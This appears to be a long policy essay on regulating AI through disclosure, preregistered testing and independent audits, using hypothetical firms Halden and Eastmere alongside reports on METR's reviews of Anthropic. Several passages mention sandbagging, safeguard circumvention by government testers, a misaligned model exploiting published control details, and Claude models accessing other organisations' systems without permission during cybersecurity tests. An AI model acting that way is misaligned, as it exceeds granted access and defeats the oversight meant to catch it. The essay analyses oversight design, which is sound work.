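Outsiders know least about how developers use their own models internally. The AI Agent Index covers only publicly available products, so it leaves out anything that exists only inside a company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train and run other models. It includes models that the public can also use, because ChatGPT or Claude may have far more access inside the company that developed it than outside.

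Developers have no standard procedure for reporting how they use their own models internally, and the public record consists mostly of scattered remarks. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report which tasks their internal models do, how long the models run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

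Companies may also test internal systems less thoroughly than released ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether they assess both in the same way, and warns that they may discover faults only after something has gone wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that some rules cover only external release, while others exempt research without defining where research ends and ordinary business begins. If Halden used H-7 to screen its own job applicants, it might call this a research trial, and nothing it published would reveal the practice.

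### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

Companies often give only general reasons for not disclosing information. Anthropic gave the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google for 30, though Google sometimes gave a specific reason. A reason that justifies withholding information from the public may not justify withholding it from a regulator that can keep it confidential. Partnership on AI observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure, and argues that private disclosure alone can't create public trust.

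Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding some information from the public. Google argued that figures for computing power and model size, combined with details of the architecture and training data, could help competitors work out its methods. Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run well before release and push rivals to speed up their own research. But trade secrecy is a much stronger reason to withhold information about how a model is built than information about how it performs. If Halden published how often H-7 misses a drug interaction, competitors would learn almost nothing about how to build H-7.

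The wide range of scores also suggests that companies can choose how much to disclose. IBM scored 95 and published the cost of building a model, about $10 million, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM may have had less to lose, since its model was small and its business customers want reassurance. In any case, a regulator isn't a competitor, so Halden couldn't fairly refuse to hand over the file, though it could fairly demand secure storage and penalties for officials who leak.

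Security is the strongest reason for withholding details from the public. If Halden published a working method for getting past H-7's safeguards, people would use it. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could exploit published details of the controls meant to restrain it. A general description is much less dangerous. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index described how they prevent theft of their models. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

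Showing the details to a few trusted outsiders can improve security. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their safety classifiers. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator with poor security could become a target itself, so it should inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises rather than go without it.

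Customer confidentiality explains only part of why developers disclose so little. Wan and colleagues generally gave a company the point if it stated clearly that a contract prevented disclosure, yet the average impact score was only 29%. Patients' conversations should stay private, and a bank may not want rivals to know which tools it is trying out, but a developer can publish totals by sector without revealing either. Partnership on AI found that providers hosting their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Halden could also state in its contracts that it will tell the regulator which customers use H-7 for licensed purposes.

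Companies withhold information partly to avoid legal exposure, but this is a weak justification. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing a model's risks could invite claims from people it has harmed. Those people have some of the best reasons to see the evidence. The threat of lawsuits might also lead a company to test less, so that it has nothing to disclose. Lawmakers therefore have some reason to limit how claimants can use candid safety tests in court, but no reason to let companies hide the tests from a regulator, which can make testing a condition of the licence.

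Companies rarely cite embarrassment, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge it as a concern. A developer that let its models work for days with little human review might attract criticism if it said so. A brief public summary would reduce the damage to its reputation, but the regulator might still object when it saw the details. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit when somebody spots a problem before it causes a serious incident, but this may not persuade a developer that expects the regulator to end the practice.

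## What can a regulator conclude when results are withheld?

Suppose Halden tells neither the public nor the regulator how often H-7 misses a dangerous drug interaction. Economic theory suggests that an official with no other evidence should expect H-7 to be worse than average, because a developer with above-average results would normally want people to see them.

### Why silence should signal the worst

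*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. (Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.) Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and that the seller knows how many. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or state only a minimum, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, buyers can infer that an unlabelled box is empty.

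Suppose that many developers sell prescription assistants whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer knows its own score. If they all kept quiet, the regulator would value each assistant at the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once they had published, the average among the silent developers would be 0.25. Those above 0.25 would then publish too, followed by those above 0.125. This process, called unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing. The regulator could then treat silence as proof of the worst score, without requiring disclosure.

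The argument holds only under strong conditions. Outsiders must be able to verify a published result, and publishing it must be free. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information and reason correctly about why the seller is withholding it. The AI industry doesn't meet all of these conditions. Only four of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published risk evaluations at release, and the other nine can't all have had the worst possible results.

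Grossman also considered products whose quality is too hard to describe or verify. Buyers can still see whether such a product breaks down, so they should be suspicious of a seller who refuses to give a full warranty. On this reasoning, Doctronic's attempt to cap its liability was a bad sign. But the inference is weaker for medical software, because Grossman assumed that breakdowns depend only on the product, and a patient can also be harmed by forgetting to mention a medicine.

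### Innocent reasons for silence

One reason a developer might withhold results is the cost of disclosure. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, sets out Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model. Let *c* be the cost of disclosure, measured on the same scale as quality, and let *T* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and withholding. Publishing leaves that developer with *T* − *c*. Silent developers have scores between 0 and *T*, so the regulator values them at *T*/2. Setting the two equal gives *T* = 2*c*.

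If disclosure costs a large developer 0.05, it stays silent only when its score is below 0.1, so a regulator should estimate a silent developer's score at 0.05. The same expense might be 0.2 for a start-up with few customers, which would then stay silent with any score below 0.4, and the estimate would be 0.2. A regulator should therefore infer less from a small firm's silence. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, and the regulator learns nothing from silence.

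A firm may also withhold good news because competitors could benefit from it. Smith notes that a firm tends to keep quiet when the news would encourage its rivals to expand or enter the market. Halden, for example, might hide figures that showed enormous demand from hospitals. Filing confidentially with a regulator removes most of this risk, but the firm must still pay to prepare the evidence.

A developer may also have no results to publish. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. In the model that Smith teaches, the manager might have no information and can't prove it. Firms with bad results can then withhold them and be mistaken for firms that have none.

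Let *p* be the chance that a developer has results, and *v* the value the regulator puts on silence. A developer whose results are below *v* does better by keeping quiet. The silent developers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no results, and their average quality is 0.5. A further share *pv* have poor results, and their average quality is *v*/2. The regulator's valuation has to match the average of the whole silent group:

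*v* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pv*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pv*]

Multiplying out and rearranging gives *v*² = (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)². If *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*, then *v* = *s*(1 − *v*), and so

*v* = *s*/(1 + *s*)

For every 100 developers, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance that a developer has results | Silent with no results | Silent with poor results | Average quality of silent developers |
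|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 21 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 1 | 9 | 0.09 |

An official who accused a silent developer of hiding results would be right about 30% of the time if half of developers have results, and about two-thirds of the time if 90% do. Mandatory testing therefore makes silence more informative, even if publishing is optional. But it also makes silence more damaging for a developer that really has no results. Its product is average, at 0.5, but the regulator values it at 0.24 or 0.09, depending on how many developers have results.

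A regulator can infer more about withheld results if it knows that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreements under which a developer hosts an outside review and can block publication of the findings, but the purpose and dates of the review still become public. Readers would then know that findings existed, and might be suspicious if the developer blocked them. A licence application could serve much the same purpose by asking whether the applicant has run each relevant test, and how many times, with penalties for false answers. The regulator could then distinguish a start-up that truthfully answered "no" from companies hiding bad results, as long as inspectors or whistleblowers had a fair chance of exposing a lie.

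Unravelling can also fail because people are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to share it with another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas under full unravelling they would have withheld only the very worst. Many of the uninformed players weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

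Such trust rewards developers for staying silent, as an invented example shows. Suppose every developer has results and can publish them free. Half of hospitals assume that a silent developer is average, while the other half correctly estimate how silent developers score. Developers with scores below one-third would then stay silent, and hospitals would value them at one-third on average, double their true average of one-sixth. A hospital that buys one system may never find out what the developer withheld. A regulator handles many applications, so it can get the feedback that hospitals lack. Its officials could write down their guess for each missing result and compare it with the real figure when they obtain it.

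### Publishing the best of nine tries

A developer can report a true score and still mislead a regulator, by running a test several times and reporting only the best result. Suppose each score is pure luck, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, *k* independent scores divide that range into *k* + 1 equal gaps, so the expected best score is *k*/(*k* + 1). A single try averages 0.5, while the best of nine averages 0.9, even though the product is no better.

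Eastmere's draft licence ends the first stage of review once doctors agree with more than 98% of renewals in a drug group. In a batch of 250, that allows at most four disagreements. If the assistant's true rate of agreement is 97%, it should fail, but it would still pass a single batch by luck about 13% of the time. If Eastmere tried nine separate batches and reported only the best, the chance of a pass would rise to about 71%.

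*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers, and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Reka, a small start-up, tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they also ran a direct test by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company could have gained several places by submitting the same model twice and publishing the higher score.

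The formula overstates the effect when the tries are similar. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so they provide fewer chances of a lucky score than unrelated models would. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that a winner picked from 27 related variants needs the same margin of victory as one picked from 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how similar the variants are.

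An outsider usually doesn't know how many variants there were or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden tries it would take before a published lead stopped being good evidence. When they examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on another leaderboard, 391 were too small to count as evidence even if nobody had made any hidden tries. A regulator could ask the same question about Eastmere's results. If doctors agreed with all 250 renewals in a batch, the result would be convincing even as the best of nine, because an assistant with a true agreement rate of 97% would produce such a batch in nine tries less than 1% of the time.

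Trying several versions is a normal part of development, and the version with the highest score may really be the best. To find out, Eastmere should choose a version using one set of cases and then test it on a fresh set. It should report the second score in the application.

### Registering tests and filing every run

Medicine has had to deal with selective reporting for much longer than AI has. Most jurisdictions require the sponsor of a clinical trial to register its methods and analysis plan with a regulator in advance, according to Carro, Burnell and colleagues in *PREP-Eval*. They propose a similar protocol for AI, in which the evaluator sets the goals, designs the test and registers the plan before running the test. The evaluator can change the plan later but has to record and justify each change. Carro and colleagues intend the protocol particularly for small and medium-sized teams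 that have no established procedure.

There is little sign that published AI results were registered in advance. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to an advance registration in their records of 635 benchmarks, and the field was empty in every record. The field is part of their own tool, so some registrations may exist elsewhere.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a working example. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their full protocol, including rules for which future models would qualify, and then ran it on six models released after that date. They couldn't have adjusted the method to suit those six models, because none was available when they registered it.

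Eastmere could use future patients in the same way. Before the trial, it would register the snapshot, the instructions, the drug group, the pass mark and the rule for counting a disagreement, and commit to using all of the next 250 eligible requests. Because the draft licence asks for agreement on "at least 250" renewals, Eastmere could otherwise keep adding cases until the agreement rate rose above 98%. The regulator should fix the number in advance, or set a stricter pass mark for an applicant that wants to keep counting.

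Registration doesn't prevent an applicant from practising on the test first. If Halden already had the test questions, it could run the test ten times in secret and register the eleventh attempt. The regulator should therefore use cases that the applicant can't have seen, such as future patients or questions it releases only after registration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested, and whether their robustness checks were genuine or added afterwards. A licensing official could ask the same questions.

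Applicants should also have to file the result of every registered run. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, but a regulator could keep the failures confidential. Applicants should have to report abandoned runs too, or a developer could avoid filing a bad result by stopping the run early. Requiring a report of every experiment would be impractical, because a developer may run thousands of small checks while fixing faults. A workable rule would cover all runs of a registered test, plus any earlier run of that test on a version the developer considered releasing. This is reasonably fair to small firms, because registering a plan takes little more than a form and a firm that runs fewer tests has less to file.

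### What should happen when evidence is missing?

With a register, the regulator can also see when a result is overdue. If Eastmere registers a trial on blood thinners and never files the outcome, the regulator knows that Eastmere planned the trial and can demand an explanation. The regulator still needs a rule for applicants who can't or won't supply the evidence.

The simplest rule is to refuse any application with missing results. Applicants would then have to run the tests and submit the results, and officials wouldn't have to guess why any were missing. Refusal is right for prescription renewals, where a missing result could conceal a fatal error. But it is hard on small firms, because a trial that costs $300,000 is a minor expense for Halden and could be a year's budget for a start-up with an equally good product. Lowering the standard for the start-up would put its patients at risk,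 so the regulator could instead pay for the trial or supply the doctors who review it. It should also publish the list of required evidence before anyone applies, so that small firms don't spend money on the wrong tests.

A regulator could instead grant a narrower licence. If Eastmere has good results for cholesterol drugs and none for blood thinners, the regulator can license the assistant to renew only cholesterol drugs. It doesn't need to know whether Eastmere skipped the blood thinner trial or withheld its results, because blood thinners are excluded in either case. This rule suits small firms best, since they can start with the use they can afford to test and pay for later trials from their income. It works only if the missing evidence concerns a separate use. Without results on whether the assistant opens the right patient's record, for example, no drug group would be safe to license.

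A shorter licence is riskier, because the system goes into service for the use that nobody has shown to be safe. Three months of unsupervised renewals can injure as many patients under a temporary licence as under a permanent one. A short licence makes sense when the operator can collect the missing evidence during the term and somebody checks each output before it can do harm. For Eastmere, a doctor would approve every renewal. The regulator should also refuse to extend the licence if the operator doesn't produce the evidence, or a company could operate indefinitely on a series of temporary licences. Small firms would benefit from the early income, but they would have to pay for the doctors.

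The regulator could also assume that a missing result is the worst plausible one, as Grossman's buyers do. Suppose Eastmere has translation results for 11 of its 12 languages. The regulator could assume that the twelfth result is as bad as the worst from any comparable system, then ask whether the qualified translator who checks each leaflet would catch that many errors. If so, it could approve all 12 languages. For renewals, assuming the worst plausible result would almost always mean refusal.

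This presumption would penalize developers that have no results to disclose. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 developers have results. If disclosure is free and the regulator announces that it will count silence as zero, every developer with a score above zero will disclose it, including the 22 that would otherwise have hidden poor results. Only the ten without results will stay silent. Their average quality is 0.5, so the presumption would be too harsh on nearly all of them, and many would probably be small firms. Officials who noticed this would be tempted to make exceptions, but if they started treating silent firms as average, developers with poor results would hide them again.

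The regulator can make the presumption fairer by giving firms that haven't tested their systems an affordable way to avoid it. A small firm could declare that it has no results and ask for a subsidised test, and the regulator would suspend the presumption until the test was complete. The firm wouldn't get a licence for the use being tested in the meantime, and it would have to agree beforehand that the regulator would receive the result, good or bad.

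## What must an auditor see, and who should the auditor be?

Once Eastmere has filed its renewals trial and Halden has filed its tests of H-7, the regulator has numbers from two companies that both want the licence. An auditor has to check the evidence behind those numbers, and how much the auditor needs to see depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can test whether the assistant refuses to renew an unlisted drug, but questioning the assistant won't show how many failed trials Eastmere left out of its application.

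### What each kind of access can establish

Auditors still describe their level of access in the terms that Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send requests to a system and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gave to other possible answers. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the auditor can study or alter it. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. At the time, external auditors mostly had black-box access.

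Sending requests is a good way to measure common errors. If an auditor gives Eastmere's assistant 300 randomly chosen renewals and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would handle all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time. Rare errors are much harder to catch. An auditor who sent 3,000 requests would have about a 3% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests. At 2 million requests a month, Eastmere's staff and patients would encounter it about 20 times each month.

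An auditor who can see the model's intermediate outputs can notice near misses. Two versions of the assistant might both refer a patient on blood thinners to a doctor, one with a probability of 99% and the other with 52%. Their answers look the same until somebody rewords the request. Many models also write out their reasoning first, and that text may mention a drug interaction that the final answer omits. This reasoning isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer, so an auditor can use it to find problems but not to rule them out.

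With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether a few examples bring back an ability that Halden says it removed. Nobody can yet fully understand a model from its weights, so white-box access makes faults easier to find but can't prove that none remain. Casper and colleagues pointed out that auditors can do much of this work through an interface to the developer's own machines, so Halden wouldn't have to hand over a copy of H-7.

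Records and interviews show how people behaved. An auditor can count the abandoned runs in Eastmere's trial logs and learn from the doctors whether they saw the assistant's recommendation before forming their own view. Collecting records for an outsider can also reveal problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for the evaluation group METR in August found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

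To check most of Eastmere's claims, an auditor needs to send the system ordinary requests and read the hospital's records thoroughly. White-box access matters more at Halden, because a hidden fault in H-7 would reach every hospital, bank and school that uses it.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the current scheme for grading audits. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions. At the higher levels the auditor examines the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. For example, Halden might show an auditor the public version of H-7 while its own staff use a version with far wider permissions.

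The costs below are loose estimates, as Brundage and colleagues admit, and the last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions, with output probabilities and written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
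| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

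At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries to get past the safeguards and looks for glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. Such an audit can establish that standard tests found no serious problem, but not that staff follow the policies or that the company has declared all its systems.

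An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, removes the safeguards to see what the model does without them, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. These audits can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they depend on the samples being representative and on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

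At AAL-3, the audit covers all the company's activities. The auditor watches for changes over several years, reviews major decisions as managers make them, and tracks computing power closely enough to notice a large undeclared training run. The certificate lapses if something important changes. A company could still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring system.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company has plenty of money and is trying to cheat. Several teams work independently, inspect sites without warning, offer rewards to whistleblowers and use hardware attestation, a chip's signed statement of which code it is running. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms-control treaties. They think governments might need it to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

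They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Many of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. But they also describe what each level misses, which gives buyers good reason to be cautious.

A licensing regulator should aim for AAL-2 for Halden, because it is the lowest level at which an auditor could expect to catch selective reporting. Most hospitals could not afford to commission a $1 million audit, but if Halden divided the cost equally among 200 licensed customers, each would pay $5,000. Eastmere would then need only a smaller audit of its own trial, access controls and logs.

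Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An audit that lasts several months could therefore end after Halden had replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject changes. An auditor could examine Halden's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each release or serious incident when it happened, and use software to monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

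### Showing evidence without publishing it

Developers have reason to worry about the security of secrets they share with an auditor. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

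One precaution is a secure reading room, where auditors read documents on the company's premises or on a monitored computer and can't take copies. Similarly, companies considering a merger each appoint a "clean team" that may read the other's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide the material, so that one auditor sees the training data and another sees the security plans.

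The auditor's material needs protection too, because if Halden could see the test questions, it could train the next version of H-7 to answer them. The software framework PySyft is meant to keep both sides' material private. Its developer, OpenMined, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure areas inside Nvidia chips. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, these trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial service.

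Auditors in a reading room can study only the files the company puts there. An embedded auditor works inside the company with access like an employee's, so they have a better chance of learning what else exists. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access to its premises and researchers.

Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much this would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought six people couldn't audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.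 Anthropic could meet Krell's objection by admitting more people. Kalkar and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that auditors who work on a developer's terms may end up answering the developer's questions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) similarly notes that METR's access depends on company policy. A right of access written into the licence would remove that dependence.

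Developers could also give evidence directly to the regulator, as with the voluntary, confidential Foundation Model Device Master Files that the FDA floated in August 2026. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures, health care test results, performance for different groups of patients, and commitments about updates.

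Halden could file this information about H-7 with the FDA once. With Halden's permission, a company that built a medical device on H-7 could then cite the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could read the file without showing it to the company. Filing would not authorise H-7 for any medical use, so the company would still have to prove its own device safe and effective.

A master file would address the secrecy problem, but Halden would write it, and an FDA reviewer would still need some way to check that its evidence is true. Halden would also decide who could cite the file, so it could favour its own medical products by refusing competitors permission. A licensing regulator that adopted the idea should have an auditor verify the file and require Halden to let every licence applicant that uses H-7 cite it. The regulator should also tie each file to a snapshot.

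### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic give a rare view of what an outsider can learn from unpublished evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic released a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developer intends. In support, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

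METR's review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

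The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A more capable model could therefore remove the main reason for the favourable conclusion. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

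The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they had little means of checking the evidence itself because they had only the company's report.

In a later, more extensive assessment, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, mainly to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic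 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The auditor's access in this assessment had several features of an AAL-2 audit, but the public could check very little of the assessment. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted passages. It had included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With such a statement, readers at least know when they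 are relying on the auditor's word.

In both reviews of the August report, the unpublished evidence was less favourable to Anthropic than the published evidence. Economic theory predicts this, although two reviews of one company can't show how common it is. A company's right to veto publication is more troubling than redaction, because it could leave the public with only the flattering reviews. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, but the regulator shouldn't let Halden have one. The regulator should receive every audit report in full and decide which passages to withhold from the public.

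A developer still needs a fair chance to correct mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free credits to run them. METR therefore has no paying client to please, but it still needs companies to keep cooperating, and any of them could stop after a harsh review.

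Auditors paid by the companies they examine have a stronger reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare these auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get a AAA rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

The best test of a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, and each factory chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own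 auditors. Under the new rules, auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians repeated a random sample of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved.

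Eastmere's renewals trial is similar enough for these results to be useful. The draft licence requires more than 98% agreement, and an auditor hired by Eastmere would be tempted to report a figure just above that, such as 98.4%. Rechecking a sample of the auditor's work would strongly deter this. If an auditor concealed ten errors among 250 renewals and other doctors rechecked a random fifth of the cases, they would have about a 90% chance of examining at least one of the ten, though they would still have to recognise it as an error.

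The trial is a weaker guide to auditing H-7. Technicians can measure dust in a chimney with a standard instrument, so the main problem in Gujarat was getting auditors to report the truth. No instrument measures misalignment, and an honest auditor with a fixed fee could still miss it. Repeating the test wouldn't help if everybody used the same inadequate method. Random assignment also requires enough auditors, which Gujarat had. Duflo and colleagues changed several rules together, so a regulator that copied only the central payment couldn't count on the same improvement.

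Lawmakers also have to decide who is liable when an audit goes wrong. A developer might sue auditors for probing its system, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, support safe harbours that would protect outside evaluators. An injured patient might also sue an auditor who had carelessly passed a dangerous product. Brundage and colleagues want to protect only auditors who work in good faith and follow established good practice, without leaving a gap in liability. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would go further and give verification organisations immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

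Under such broad immunity, an auditor could skip basic checks and risk little more than its licence to audit. Unlimited liability would also be a problem, because a small auditor could go bankrupt over one missed fault in a system used by millions. A sensible compromise would make auditors liable for negligence within the agreed scope of the audit, and require them to carry insurance. Eastmere and Halden should remain responsible to patients for their own mistakes. If a clean audit excused them, they would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

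### Independent verification organisations

Several American states have begun to legislate for independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An IVO is a licensed body of experts, independent of the companies it examines, that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers have designed IVOs mainly to look for catastrophic risks in frontier models. In November 2026 they proposed a way for IVOs to examine ordinary deployments as well, such as software that screens job applicants.

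Much of their design would suit an approved-use licence. An IVO's finding would apply only to a stated version, purpose, group of users and setting. A good result for renewals at Eastmere would therefore not officially cover another hospital, or the same assistant after Halden replaced H-7. Lawmakers would decide which uses need an independent check, considering how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts and how vulnerable the affected people are. Kalkar and colleagues would not require an IVO for every AI tool. Under these criteria, Eastmere's leaflets might need only an internal test.

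A separate oversight body would approve organisations as IVOs for particular kinds of work, so a firm that evaluates classroom tutors couldn't automatically audit prescriptions. The body would review a random selection of the IVOs' work, along with high-stakes cases and credible complaints, but would carry out no evaluations itself. It could make an IVO repeat poor work at the IVO's own expense, or withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues likewise want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies.

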